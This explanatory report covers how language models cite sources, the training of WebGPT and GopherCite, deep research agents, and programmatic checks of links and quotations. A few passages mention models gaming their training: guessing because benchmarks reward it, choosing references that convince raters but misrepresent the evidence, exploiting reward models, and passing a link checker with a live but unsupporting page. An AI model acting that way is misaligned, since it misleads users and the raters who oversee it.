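# Verified quotations and citation checks for language model answers

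## What a cited answer is and what a citation check asks

A language model is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. A cited answer is an answer from such a model with links to web pages or documents, sometimes with quotations from them, attached to the statements they are supposed to support. A citation check is a procedure in which a person or another program compares the answer with this evidence. Cited answers began as a research project and are now an ordinary product. Web search is standard at all the major providers, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). Each provider also offers a "deep research" mode, in which an agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with links.

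### One answer, six questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether standing desks help against back pain. (The example is invented, and so is the trial in it.) The answer has two sentences:

> Standing desks reduce lower back pain. In a trial at a Dutch insurance company, office workers who switched to one reported less pain after twelve weeks.

A quotation appears below it, with a link to the trial report on a journal's website: "After twelve weeks the standing-desk group reported less lower back pain than the group at ordinary desks." Each of the two sentences makes one checkable assertion, called a claim. The trial report is the source, and the quoted sentence is the passage.

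Is this answer properly cited? That runs together at least six questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is the quotation exact?
3. Does the passage support the claim?
4. Is the claim true?
5. Did the source shape the answer?
6. Is the answer fair as a whole?

The link may be dead, either because the journal has removed the page or because the model made up an address that resembles the journal's real ones. To tell these cases apart, Rao and colleagues look for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If there is a copy, the address once worked, and if there isn't, it probably never did. Among the ten models and agents they compared on one set of research questions, between 3 and 13 per cent of the links were dead and had no archived copy.

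Even if the page opens, the quotation may be wrong. It may have dropped "slightly" from the report's "slightly less lower back pain", or the page may contain no such sentence at all, which Rao and colleagues call a fabricated snippet. A program can check the wording by searching the page for the quoted words. If they are there, it will report a match, even if the next sentence of the report says that the difference could be due to chance.

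A passage supports a claim if a reader who has only the passage and its context would agree that the claim is in it. In the desk answer, the passage supports the claim about the trial, provided that the context (the title of the report, say) identifies the insurance company. It does not support the claim that standing desks reduce back pain, because that claim is about standing desks in general and the passage is about one group of workers in one trial. Checks of support usually go claim by claim because the same quotation and link can support one sentence in an answer but not another.

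Even if the answer left out the general claim and kept only the supported one, that claim could still be false. If the researchers had swapped the labels of the two groups in a spreadsheet, the people at ordinary desks would be the ones who felt better, but the passage would read the same and support the claim just as well. A true claim can also come with a link that the model made up.

A claim can be true and supported by its cited source without having come from that source. The model may have written the claim from its training data, with a page that agreed added afterwards. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of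 Germany and cites a page that contains that fact. The output is the same whether the model took the fact from the page or already had it, so comparing the answer with the source can't show which happened. Someone who only wants the fact may not care, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the answer depends on. If the source were corrected, a system that had never drawn on it would go on giving the old answer.

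Last, suppose that the trial was sound and the model did draw on it, but nine other trials found no benefit. If the answer mentions only the one trial, a check would reject none of its sentences, yet the reader comes away believing something the research does not support. Slant is the gap between the overall impression an answer gives and what the available evidence as a whole supports.

Existence, exactness and support build on one another, since nobody can compare a claim with a passage on a page that does not exist. In principle, a checker can settle all three using only the answer and the cited page. Judging truth, influence or fairness also requires other sources on the subject or experiments on the system that produced the text.

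Scores on these questions can differ widely. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write web research reports and scored each citation on whether the link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether the page backed the claim. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link opened, 94 per cent of the pages were on topic, and 48 per cent backed the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the last measure, at 77 per cent. A language model gave the scores for topic and backing, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts on backing by hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But none of the 14 models scored higher on topic than on working links, or higher on backing than on topic.

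The names of such scores can mislead. Onweller and colleagues call their last measure "factual accuracy", but a citation passes if the page supports the claim, even if the page is wrong. Wallat and colleagues point out that earlier papers used "faithfulness" for what this report calls support. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on the subject and counted 300 different metrics, which they sorted into seven dimensions. Studies often measure one dimension without the others, and they recommend that every study test factual correctness as well as support. It therefore helps to check what the judge had to decide before interpreting a published score.

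### Why developers wanted evidence

Language models write false statements that look true. These are usually called hallucinations, the term Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

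Their explanation has two parts. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a large body of text. It can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, they argue, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after this stage, even if the text contained no errors. Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. However, most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to do well on them are in effect training it to guess.

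The wording of a model's answer is a poor guide to which of its claims are guesses. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), once in full and once with a key reference missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise answered. Over both versions, 75 per cent of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for hedged ones. The models ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and stronger systems may do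 better.

Without evidence, a user can only trust a claim or research it from scratch. The people who train models face the same choice thousands of times, because much of that training depends on raters, people a developer pays to judge answers. To establish whether standing desks relieve back pain, a rater would need to find the trials, read them and weigh them against each other, and two careful raters could still disagree. A rater needs only a minute to compare the sentence about the Dutch trial with the quotation below it.

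This was the reasoning behind WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web and collected quotations for its answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) listed three benefits of references. Feedback is more accurate because support is easier to judge than truth. It is also less noisy, because raters can follow a clear procedure and so agree more often. Finally, references add transparency, because anyone can inspect what the system read and users can follow up the sources. Raters were not asked to do independent research, and a claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Comparing two answers still took about ten minutes on average, and raters agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, with half credit given when one of them called a tie. All these raters had references, so the figure does not show how much the references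 helped. The case that they helped rests instead on the argument about accuracy and noise, which is a good one.

A quotation saves the reader more work than a link does. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at Google's laboratory DeepMind. Its developers chose quotations because a reader given only a link has to search a whole page for the relevant line. When that line is shown, raters and users can judge faster whether it supports the claim, and they know exactly which words they are judging.

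### Retrieval, preference training and best-of-n sampling

To find pages to cite, a system sends a query to a search engine or a document collection and adds the text that comes back to the model's input. This step is called retrieval, and it most commonly happens before the model writes. Among the approaches in their survey that use outside documents, Schreieder and colleagues found that 58 per cent retrieve before writing, 18 per cent write first and look for sources afterwards, and 4 per cent search while writing. In the remaining 20 per cent, the user supplies the documents. The clearest case of a citation that did not shape the answer is one found after the answer was written.

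Retrieval alone doesn't let readers check an answer, because the system must also mark which page supports which claim. Retrieval also doesn't eliminate false statements. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining false statements were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining retrieved text, and rarely wild inventions. These errors are hard to spot without the source passage at hand.

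Raters' judgements shape the model through preference training. A rater sees two answers to the same question, each with its evidence, and picks the better one. Having people judge every answer the model writes during training would be impractical, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. It reads a question and an answer with its evidence, and outputs a score. In WebGPT, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent.

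Developers can use a reward model in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answering model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Best-of-n sampling leaves the answering model as it is, but draws *n* answers to the same question, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user the one with the highest score. With *n* set to 16, the person asking about standing desks would see only one of the sixteen answers. This method needs no further training, though the model has to write sixteen answers to each question instead of one.

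Either way, the system improves at what the reward model can detect. Menick and colleagues gave GopherCite's reward model the question, the answer and the chosen quotation, but deliberately withheld the rest of the document so that its scores would be based on the same text a human reader sees. In the desk example, that text leaves out the report's next sentence, about chance, and the nine trials that found nothing. Nakano and colleagues recognized that their own method gives a model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even where those references do not reflect the evidence fairly.

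## How WebGPT and GopherCite were trained to answer with evidence

OpenAI released WebGPT in December 2021, and DeepMind released GopherCite in March 2022. Each team started with a large language model that wrote fluent answers but could not look anything up or show where a claim came from. The teams divided the work between the model and the surrounding software differently, which affects what a reader can check.

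### WebGPT's browser

Nakano and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Because GPT-3 could only read and write text, they built a text-only web browser for it. At each step, the browser shows the model the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier steps. The model replies with one command, and the browser carries it out.

| Command | What the browser does |
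|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to the Bing search engine and lists the results |
| Click | Opens a link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a phrase occurs |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Stores an extract from the current page |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write the answer or to leave a nonsensical or controversial question unanswered |

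After leaving a page, the model retains only what the summary records, so it must use Quote to save anything it needs for the answer. It writes out the extract, or just the beginning and end of a longer one, and the browser searches the page for that text. If the browser finds a match, it stores the extract with the page's title and the website's name. Browsing stops when the model issues an End command, when it reaches the step limit (100 in the main tests), or when the stored extracts reach a maximum total length.

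The model then loses access to the browser and writes the answer from the question and a numbered list of its extracts. In the standing-desk example, suppose the model had saved the sentence about less back pain but not the next one, the warning about chance. It would write the answer without that warning in its input, even though it had visited the page that contained it.

One published answer, to a randomly chosen question, concerns why society treats some words as bad. The model had stored five extracts from three websites, three of them from a single Vermont Public Radio page. The answer begins by saying that there is no single reason, since each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families. The citation after that sentence points to a short extract with the same points in nearly the same order, and a rater can confirm the match in a few seconds.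 The other citations all point to one other extract from the same page, so three of the five extracts went unused.

The question came from ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Most of WebGPT's training questions also came from ELI5. To stop the model from copying the forum's answers, the researchers removed Reddit and the question site Quora from the search results and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

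### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3's training data did not include these commands, so it could not use the browser without instruction. Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, and gave them a version of the browser with buttons. The contractors answered questions with it while the software recorded every command, which produced 6,209 demonstrations that each took about 15 minutes.

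Demonstrations teach a model to imitate people, which is unlikely to make it much better than they are. To train a model that could do better, the researchers collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. At the average times they report, the demonstrations and comparisons together took more than 5,000 hours of work. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of the data, so a few people largely set the standard for a good answer.

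To compare two answers, a contractor rated how trustworthy their sources were, marked each claim with its level of support, compared the answers on several scales, and then gave an overall verdict. The instructions listed unsupported information as the first thing to consider, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core of the question. However, training used only the overall verdict, so support for claims mattered only as far as it influenced that verdict. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the finer ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

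### Four ways to use the data

The simplest of the four training methods was behaviour cloning, in which the model learned from the demonstrations to predict which command a contractor would issue next. The second method was to train the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. The researchers kept the other 5,500 or so for testing.

In the third, reinforcement learning, the imitating model ran whole browsing sessions and the reward model scored the final answers. The score included a penalty that grew as the model's behaviour drifted from that of the original imitating model, because without one, training tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. At the end of each session the model also wrote 15 more answers from the same extracts. The researchers had noticed that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, although it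 took far fewer steps. The extra practice made training about twice as efficient.

The fourth method was best-of-n sampling, which selected one answer from 4, 16 or 64 candidates. Each candidate came from its own browsing session, so best-of-64 required 64 sessions for each question.

Contractors preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the imitating model 68 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer to the imitating model's 58 per cent of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought little benefit, and the researchers left it out of their main system.

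Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why best-of-n, which generates many answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The web is unpredictable, and a model that browses 64 times can choose an answer after seeing which pages were useful. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers produced by imitation-trained models and best-of-n, which may have made its mistakes easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Finally, reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, while best-of-n does not. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and because the result comes from one reward model and one training set, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach browsing in general.

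Both stages improved slowly with more data. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitating model's reward score by about 0.13, which means its answers would be preferred about 53 per cent of the time under the formula given earlier. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 per cent more accurate.

### How good WebGPT's answers were

The largest WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used best-of-64 sampling. On ELI5 questions it had not trained on, raters preferred its answers to the contractors' own demonstrations 56 per cent of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half a win. The best earlier system won 23 per cent of its comparisons with the Reddit answers, although it used much less computing power.

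The smaller number, from the contest with the demonstrations, is more informative because both sides had used the same browser and showed their extracts, so raters could judge support. The result suggests that the comparisons taught the model something that imitation could not, because a perfect imitator should win only half the time. Nakano and colleagues note that the model may also have won because training on many people's work led it to make fewer random slips than any one of them. But the raters followed the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, so they measured how well the system satisfied the kind of judge it had been trained to please.

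For the Reddit test, the researchers removed all citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters, who got only brief instructions. This made the comparison fairer to Reddit users, who seldom cite anything, but it also means that the 69 per cent result doesn't measure the quality of WebGPT's evidence. The Reddit answers were not always strong, since many questions on the forum attract only a few quick replies. People also go there for original, simple explanations, which the raters were not asked to look for.

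Neither percentage measures how often the evidence supports an answer, because an answer with an unsupported sentence can still win a comparison if the other answer is worse.

### GopherCite's claim and quotation

Menick and colleagues designed GopherCite around the question of how often a single claim came with adequate evidence. GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Its answers follow a fixed template of a claim, a document title and a quotation from that document. Punctuation marks separate the three parts so that software can extract them and display the quotation in its own box.

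For example, when asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated, GopherCite produces the claim that they originated in western Asia. It also gives the source's title, "The History and Domestication of Goats", and a quotation stating that people domesticated goats from the wild bezoar ibex of western Asia.

The software does the searching for the model by passing the user's question to Google unchanged and fetching the top results. The model reads text from those pages before it writes. When it writes a quotation, its output is restricted to words that are on the page.

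Because a language model writes from left to right, the order of the template matters. Write *c* for the text of the retrieved pages. The probability of a whole answer is then a product of two terms:

P(claim, quotation | question, *c*) = P(claim | question, *c*) × P(quotation | claim, question, *c*)

GopherCite first writes a claim based on the question and the pages, then chooses a quotation to support that claim. A developer can therefore supply a claim from elsewhere and have the model complete the template with evidence for it. WebGPT instead collects extracts first and then writes its answer. GopherCite's quotation is closer to a justification for something the model has already written, and Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that it shows why the model made the claim.

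### Learning from ratings in a loop

No collection of answers in this template existed when the project began. Instead of paying people to write them, the team showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it produce tens of thousands of candidates. Raters threw out the bad ones. What remained was enough to start a cycle of four steps:

1. The current best models write answers, and raters judge them in pairs.
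2. Gopher trains on the answers that passed, which teaches it the template and a basic ability to quote.
3. A reward model trains on the raters' preferences.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answering model to score higher with the reward model.

The improved models then write the next batch of answers for the raters. The team ran this cycle four times on questions with short factual answers, then twice more on ELI5 questions, which call for explanations.

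In step 2, the model was trained on only about 5,000 examples, for as short a time as possible, to keep the variety of the original Gopher's answers. Best-of-n sampling depends on this variety, because drawing 64 answers doesn't help if they are all alike.

Before stating a preference, raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply that someone might give in conversation, and supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true".

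An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that sentence. Raters marked the reply as supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a passage about the town's team. That answer was plausible but not supported, presumably because the quotation doesn't mention the county or the river.

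Raters also had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. GopherCite's standard for "supported" is therefore slightly different from the one in this report, and stricter in one respect, because this report's definition allows a passage to support a false claim. Raters were not allowed to look anything up, so whether a false answer was marked down for this reason depended on what the rater already knew.

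All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. To supply training data, they also had to agree with the researchers on at least 85 per cent of a set of trial judgements. Only 24 of the 100 candidates in the first round met that standard, though the pool eventually grew to 113. The low pass rate suggests that even educated readers find it harder than expected to judge whether a quotation supports an answer.

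The team trained GopherCite's reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers. They report building 5,817 of these automatically from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia, rather than from raters' comparisons of GopherCite's answers. Some of the automatic pairs contrasted a claim and its real evidence with the same claim and a quotation made of random sentences, to teach the reward model to penalize irrelevant evidence. The researchers judged 50 of the artificial pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic label in 87 per cent of cases.

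GopherCite's reward model was given the chosen quotation but not the rest of the document. It was trained to predict which of two answers raters would prefer and whether they would find an answer both plausible and supported. WebGPT's developers had left judgements of plausibility and support out of training, but GopherCite's training gave them the same weight as the preferences.

### How often GopherCite's claims had support

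Menick and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions. The first came from Natural Questions, which pairs each question with a short answer and a Wikipedia paragraph that contains it. They removed questions that overlapped with the training data or lacked a rating for at least one system, which left 115. The second set consisted of 121 ELI5 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a majority of raters found both plausible and supported.

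| Method | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on approved answers, one attempt | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, one attempt | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Trained on approved answers, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Human-written "gold" answer and paragraph | 83.5 | – |

The samples are small, so each percentage has a 90 per cent confidence interval of about six to eight points either way. The gap between GopherCite's 80.0 and the human 83.5 is well within that. So is the difference between the two best-of-64 figures for Natural Questions, and little can be concluded from reinforcement learning scoring lower on one set and higher on the other. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of answers the model produced, which leaves less to choose from. They had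 also weighted that stage of training towards ELI5. The increase from 50.4 to 80.0 is far too large to be noise, and, as with WebGPT, most of the improvement came from choosing among many answers.

Even the human answers failed about one time in six, so the practical ceiling for a test like this lies well below 100.

The researchers kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was of moderate length, and they acknowledge that such questions are probably better posed and easier to answer with evidence. They also chose 16 samples for ELI5 and 64 for Natural Questions because those numbers gave the best results in an experiment comparing sample sizes. If that experiment used the same questions, as it appears to have, the headline results are slightly inflated.

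Raters also compared GopherCite's answers with human ones. On Natural Questions, they preferred GopherCite's answers to the gold answers 49.5 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. On ELI5, they preferred them to Reddit answers with links 42.9 per cent of the time. Menick and colleagues warn that this figure is not comparable with WebGPT's 69 per cent. WebGPT was compared with ordinary Reddit answers and GopherCite with a selection of better ones, and the raters had different instructions.

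### Declining to answer

GopherCite uses a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, but even the best may be bad. If the highest score falls below a fixed threshold, the system replies "I don't know". The developer sets the threshold, which determines how many questions the system attempts. When it attempted 70 per cent of the questions, slightly more than 90 per cent of its attempted answers on Natural Questions and slightly more than 80 per cent on ELI5 were plausible and supported.

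If those figures are taken as exactly 90 and 80, the effect of the threshold can be calculated. Answering all 115 Natural Questions items, with 80 per cent of the answers good, gives 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. Attempting only 70 per cent of the items gives about 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, so the threshold removes 15 bad answers and 20 good ones. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where the system makes more mistakes, because the threshold removes about 23 bad answers and 13 good ones. Whether the threshold is worth using depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. Most people would want it for a question about the dose of a medicine, but probably not for a pub quiz.

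Menick and colleagues also tried a threshold on the probability that the answering model assigned to its own answer, but this worked less well than a threshold on the reward model's score. The result is consistent with the models' training, since only the reward model was trained to predict how raters would judge the evidence.

GopherCite with a threshold did better than the people who wrote the gold answers, but those people had to answer every question. Their results would presumably have improved too if they could have skipped the hard ones. The threshold uses a score that predicts how raters would judge an answer when shown one quotation, so it can't be expected to catch a false claim that comes with a convincing quotation. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GopherCite's answers were often supported but rarely true, while WebGPT improved on GPT-3.

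WebGPT has no such adjustable threshold. Its model can end a session without answering, and some of the demonstrations contain answers that dodge the question, so whether it holds back depends on what it learned in training. A developer who wanted it to be more cautious would have had to retrain it or add a threshold.

### Two divisions of labour

WebGPT's model does its own searching. If the first results on standing desks are all from furniture shops, it can search again with "randomized trial" in the query. GopherCite uses only what Google returns for the user's own words, but it needed no demonstrations of browsing, which took WebGPT's contractors about 1,500 hours. Best-of-n sampling partly makes up for GopherCite's inability to search again. Each of its 64 attempts reads a single page, and the attempts take the retrieved pages in turn, so the reward model selects a source along with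 the answer, though only from the pages that the first search found.

The two models also write from very different amounts of text. WebGPT has a few short extracts, while GopherCite can take in about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 3,000 words of continuous text. GopherCite can therefore more easily take account of a qualification that comes two sentences after the passage it quotes, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so, because neither the raters nor the reward model is given that sentence. WebGPT's reward model likewise scores the answer with the extracts but without the pages they came from.

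GopherCite gives one quotation per answer, while WebGPT gives several. A single quotation is easy to check because the rater only has to decide whether one passage supports the claim. But it can't support a claim whose evidence is spread over several places. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require a list of every president's occupation. WebGPT can draw on several sources, which is a real advantage for a question like the one about standing desks, where the trials may disagree. However, raters then have more to check, and they must give one overall verdict on an answer that may mix well-supported and unsupported claims.

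### What later systems kept

The deep research agents of 2025 browse the web as WebGPT did, but they learn to do so differently. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model behind its agent learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, which had been a secondary method in WebGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that imitation teaches a model to follow the format of its tools but carries over the biases of the examples and makes little use of the results of the model's own actions.

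OpenAI also replaced the reward model, which predicted which answer people would prefer, with a reasoning model that graded each response against a known correct answer or a list of criteria. A known answer is probably harder to exploit than a prediction of raters' preferences, which may partly explain why reinforcement learning now works so much better. But a grader that checks only whether the answer is correct gives full marks even if the citations are bad, so any incentive to cite good evidence has to come from the criteria or another part of training.

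The scale is also different. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes, draws on hundreds of sources and can cite specific sentences or passages. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust. Users did not make that choice in the earlier systems, since WebGPT's contractors rated the trustworthiness of sources and GopherCite used whatever Google returned.

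Ordinary web search products mostly still let the model browse pages, but no longer have it quote them. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it, which are similar to WebGPT's commands. Each citation gives the page's address and title, along with a location that marks where in the answer the model used the source, not the relevant lines on the page. Citations from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, consist of a number and a link. Developers who supply their own material to OpenAI's models can also get line numbers, but OpenAI's *Citation formatting* tells them to ask for these in the prompt.

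Anthropic's *Citations* describes a later feature that still quotes its sources, which are documents supplied by developers. The software splits the documents into sentences and returns claims with lists of the exact passages the model cited for them. As in GopherCite, the model does not search the web for its sources, and as in WebGPT, a claim can rest on several passages. Claims are not guaranteed to have a citation. When developers use the feature to extract particular facts from a document, Anthropic advises them to check that each fact has at least one citation.

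## Checking that the source exists and the quotation is exact

When an answer does have a citation, a program can test part of it without any grasp of what the text means. The work has four steps:

1. Open the link. The program requests the page and reads the status code that the web server sends back. A code of 200 means success, 404 means that the server has no page at that address, and 403 means that it refuses access.
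2. Extract the text from the web page or PDF.
3. Search the text for the quotation.
4. Record the position of the match, so that a person can see the sentences around it.

If a reference gives only authors, a title and a year, the program has to look the work up in an index of publications instead. Many of these searches find no matching work. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabricated references in 10 to 98 per cent of responses, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35 per cent.

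### How often links fail

The earlier figure of 3 to 13 per cent for dead links with no archived copy comes from a test on 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Rao and colleagues tested the roughly 23,000 links in answers that other researchers had collected from eight models with web search and two deep research agents. The table shows five of the ten systems, all of which now have newer successors. It labels dead links with no archived copy "made up" and other dead links "stale".

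| System | Links | Dead (%) | Made up (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

A stale link suggests that the system found a real page through an out-of-date search index, while a made-up link suggests that the model composed the address itself. Rao and colleagues think OpenAI may have restricted its agent to addresses it had visited, but they could not inspect the software.

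The two agents together fabricated 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight search models. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

In a second test, three models answered 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. About 8 per cent of the 168,000 links were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. The links came from the records that each provider's software returned, which may include pages that the model found in its search but did not cite in its answer.

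Most dead links are easy to remove, because a program can find them before the user does. Rao and colleagues gave the models a tool that tests links and looks for archived copies, and let them replace links that failed. On 435 of the specialists' questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5 per cent of its final links did not work. The tool tests only whether a link works, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

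An earlier test found far more broken links, though on a different task. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and reported the results that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries in total. More than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. Across its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

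The excerpts were easy to trace, since a Google search for each one returned the original article in the first three results. But the test was hard in cases where the best response was to decline, which most of the tools rarely did. These cases arose because some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers (programs that collect web pages). The researchers also ran each query only once. They measured whether a tool could trace an excerpt to its article, not whether an article supported a claim. The task and most of the tools differ from those in Rao and colleagues' study, so the two sets of figures can't be used to measure how much links improved between the studies.

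### What a failed fetch shows

When a program can't open a page, the page may be gone, or the website may be blocking programs. Rao and colleagues took 600 links that had given unclear results and reopened them in an automated version of an ordinary browser. Only 11 per cent were dead, while 32 per cent opened normally and 57 per cent led to a paywall, a robot check or some other barrier on a working site. Of the links that had returned a 403 code, 0.3 per cent were dead. Academic publishers' sites return this code especially often, so a checker that counts it as a failure will wrongly reject many citations to journals.

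However, a barrier does not show that the article behind it exists. A site that blocks all automated visitors may do so before it looks up the address, so a made-up address can lead to the same barrier as a real one. Only 16 per cent of the 403 links displayed an actual page. It would be safer to record blocked links as unchecked than as live.

A missing archived copy is also weak evidence that a link was made up, because the Wayback Machine has never captured many real pages. Rao and colleagues call their rates of made-up links lower bounds, partly because they left out the 403 responses. But a real page that disappeared before the archive captured it counts as made up, which raises the rates.

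Even if a page opens, it may have changed since the model read it. If the quotation is missing from the current version, an archived copy from around the date of the answer can show whether it used to be there. A copy from a year earlier isn't enough to tell. Ideally, the system would store the text when it reads the page, as WebGPT's browser did with its extracts, though outsiders can use that record only if the developer shares it.

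Paywalls also make quotations harder to check, because a search tool may have had access to text that its users can't read. In the Tow Center test, the free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, even though the publisher blocked Perplexity's crawler. Some tools also linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News. A quotation can therefore be exact even when a checker can't find it at the cited address.

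### Finding the quotation on the page

Suppose the invented trial report on standing desks contains this text:

> After twelve weeks the standing-desk group reported less lower back pain than the group at ordinary desks. We did not find that standing desks reduce sick leave. We recommend them for office workers without knee problems.

A plain search compares the quotation with the page character by character. A normalised search first removes differences that rarely matter. In both texts, it turns line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces, curly quotation marks into straight ones, and capitals into lowercase. A search that also allows ellipses splits the quotation at each "…" and looks for the pieces in order. The table shows whether each kind of search would report a match.

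| Quotation in the answer | What has happened | Plain | Normalised | Ellipses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "After twelve weeks the standing-desk group reported less lower back pain" | Nothing, but the page has a line break after "twelve" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "the standing-desk group reported less lower back pain … We recommend them for office workers without knee problems" | Honest abridgement | No | No | Yes |
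| "the standing-desk group reported less sick leave" | Two fragments spliced together | No | No | No |
| "the standing-desk group reported less … sick leave" | The same splice, with the gap marked | No | No | Yes |
| "We did find that standing desks reduce sick leave" | "Not" deleted | No | No | No |
| "standing desks reduce sick leave" | Starts after "not" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We recommend them for office workers" | Stops before the condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

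A plain search can reject an accurate quotation because of a line break, so a practical matcher has to normalise the text before comparing it. But normalising too much causes false matches. For example, a matcher that removes all punctuation treats 1.5 mg and 15 mg as the same dose.

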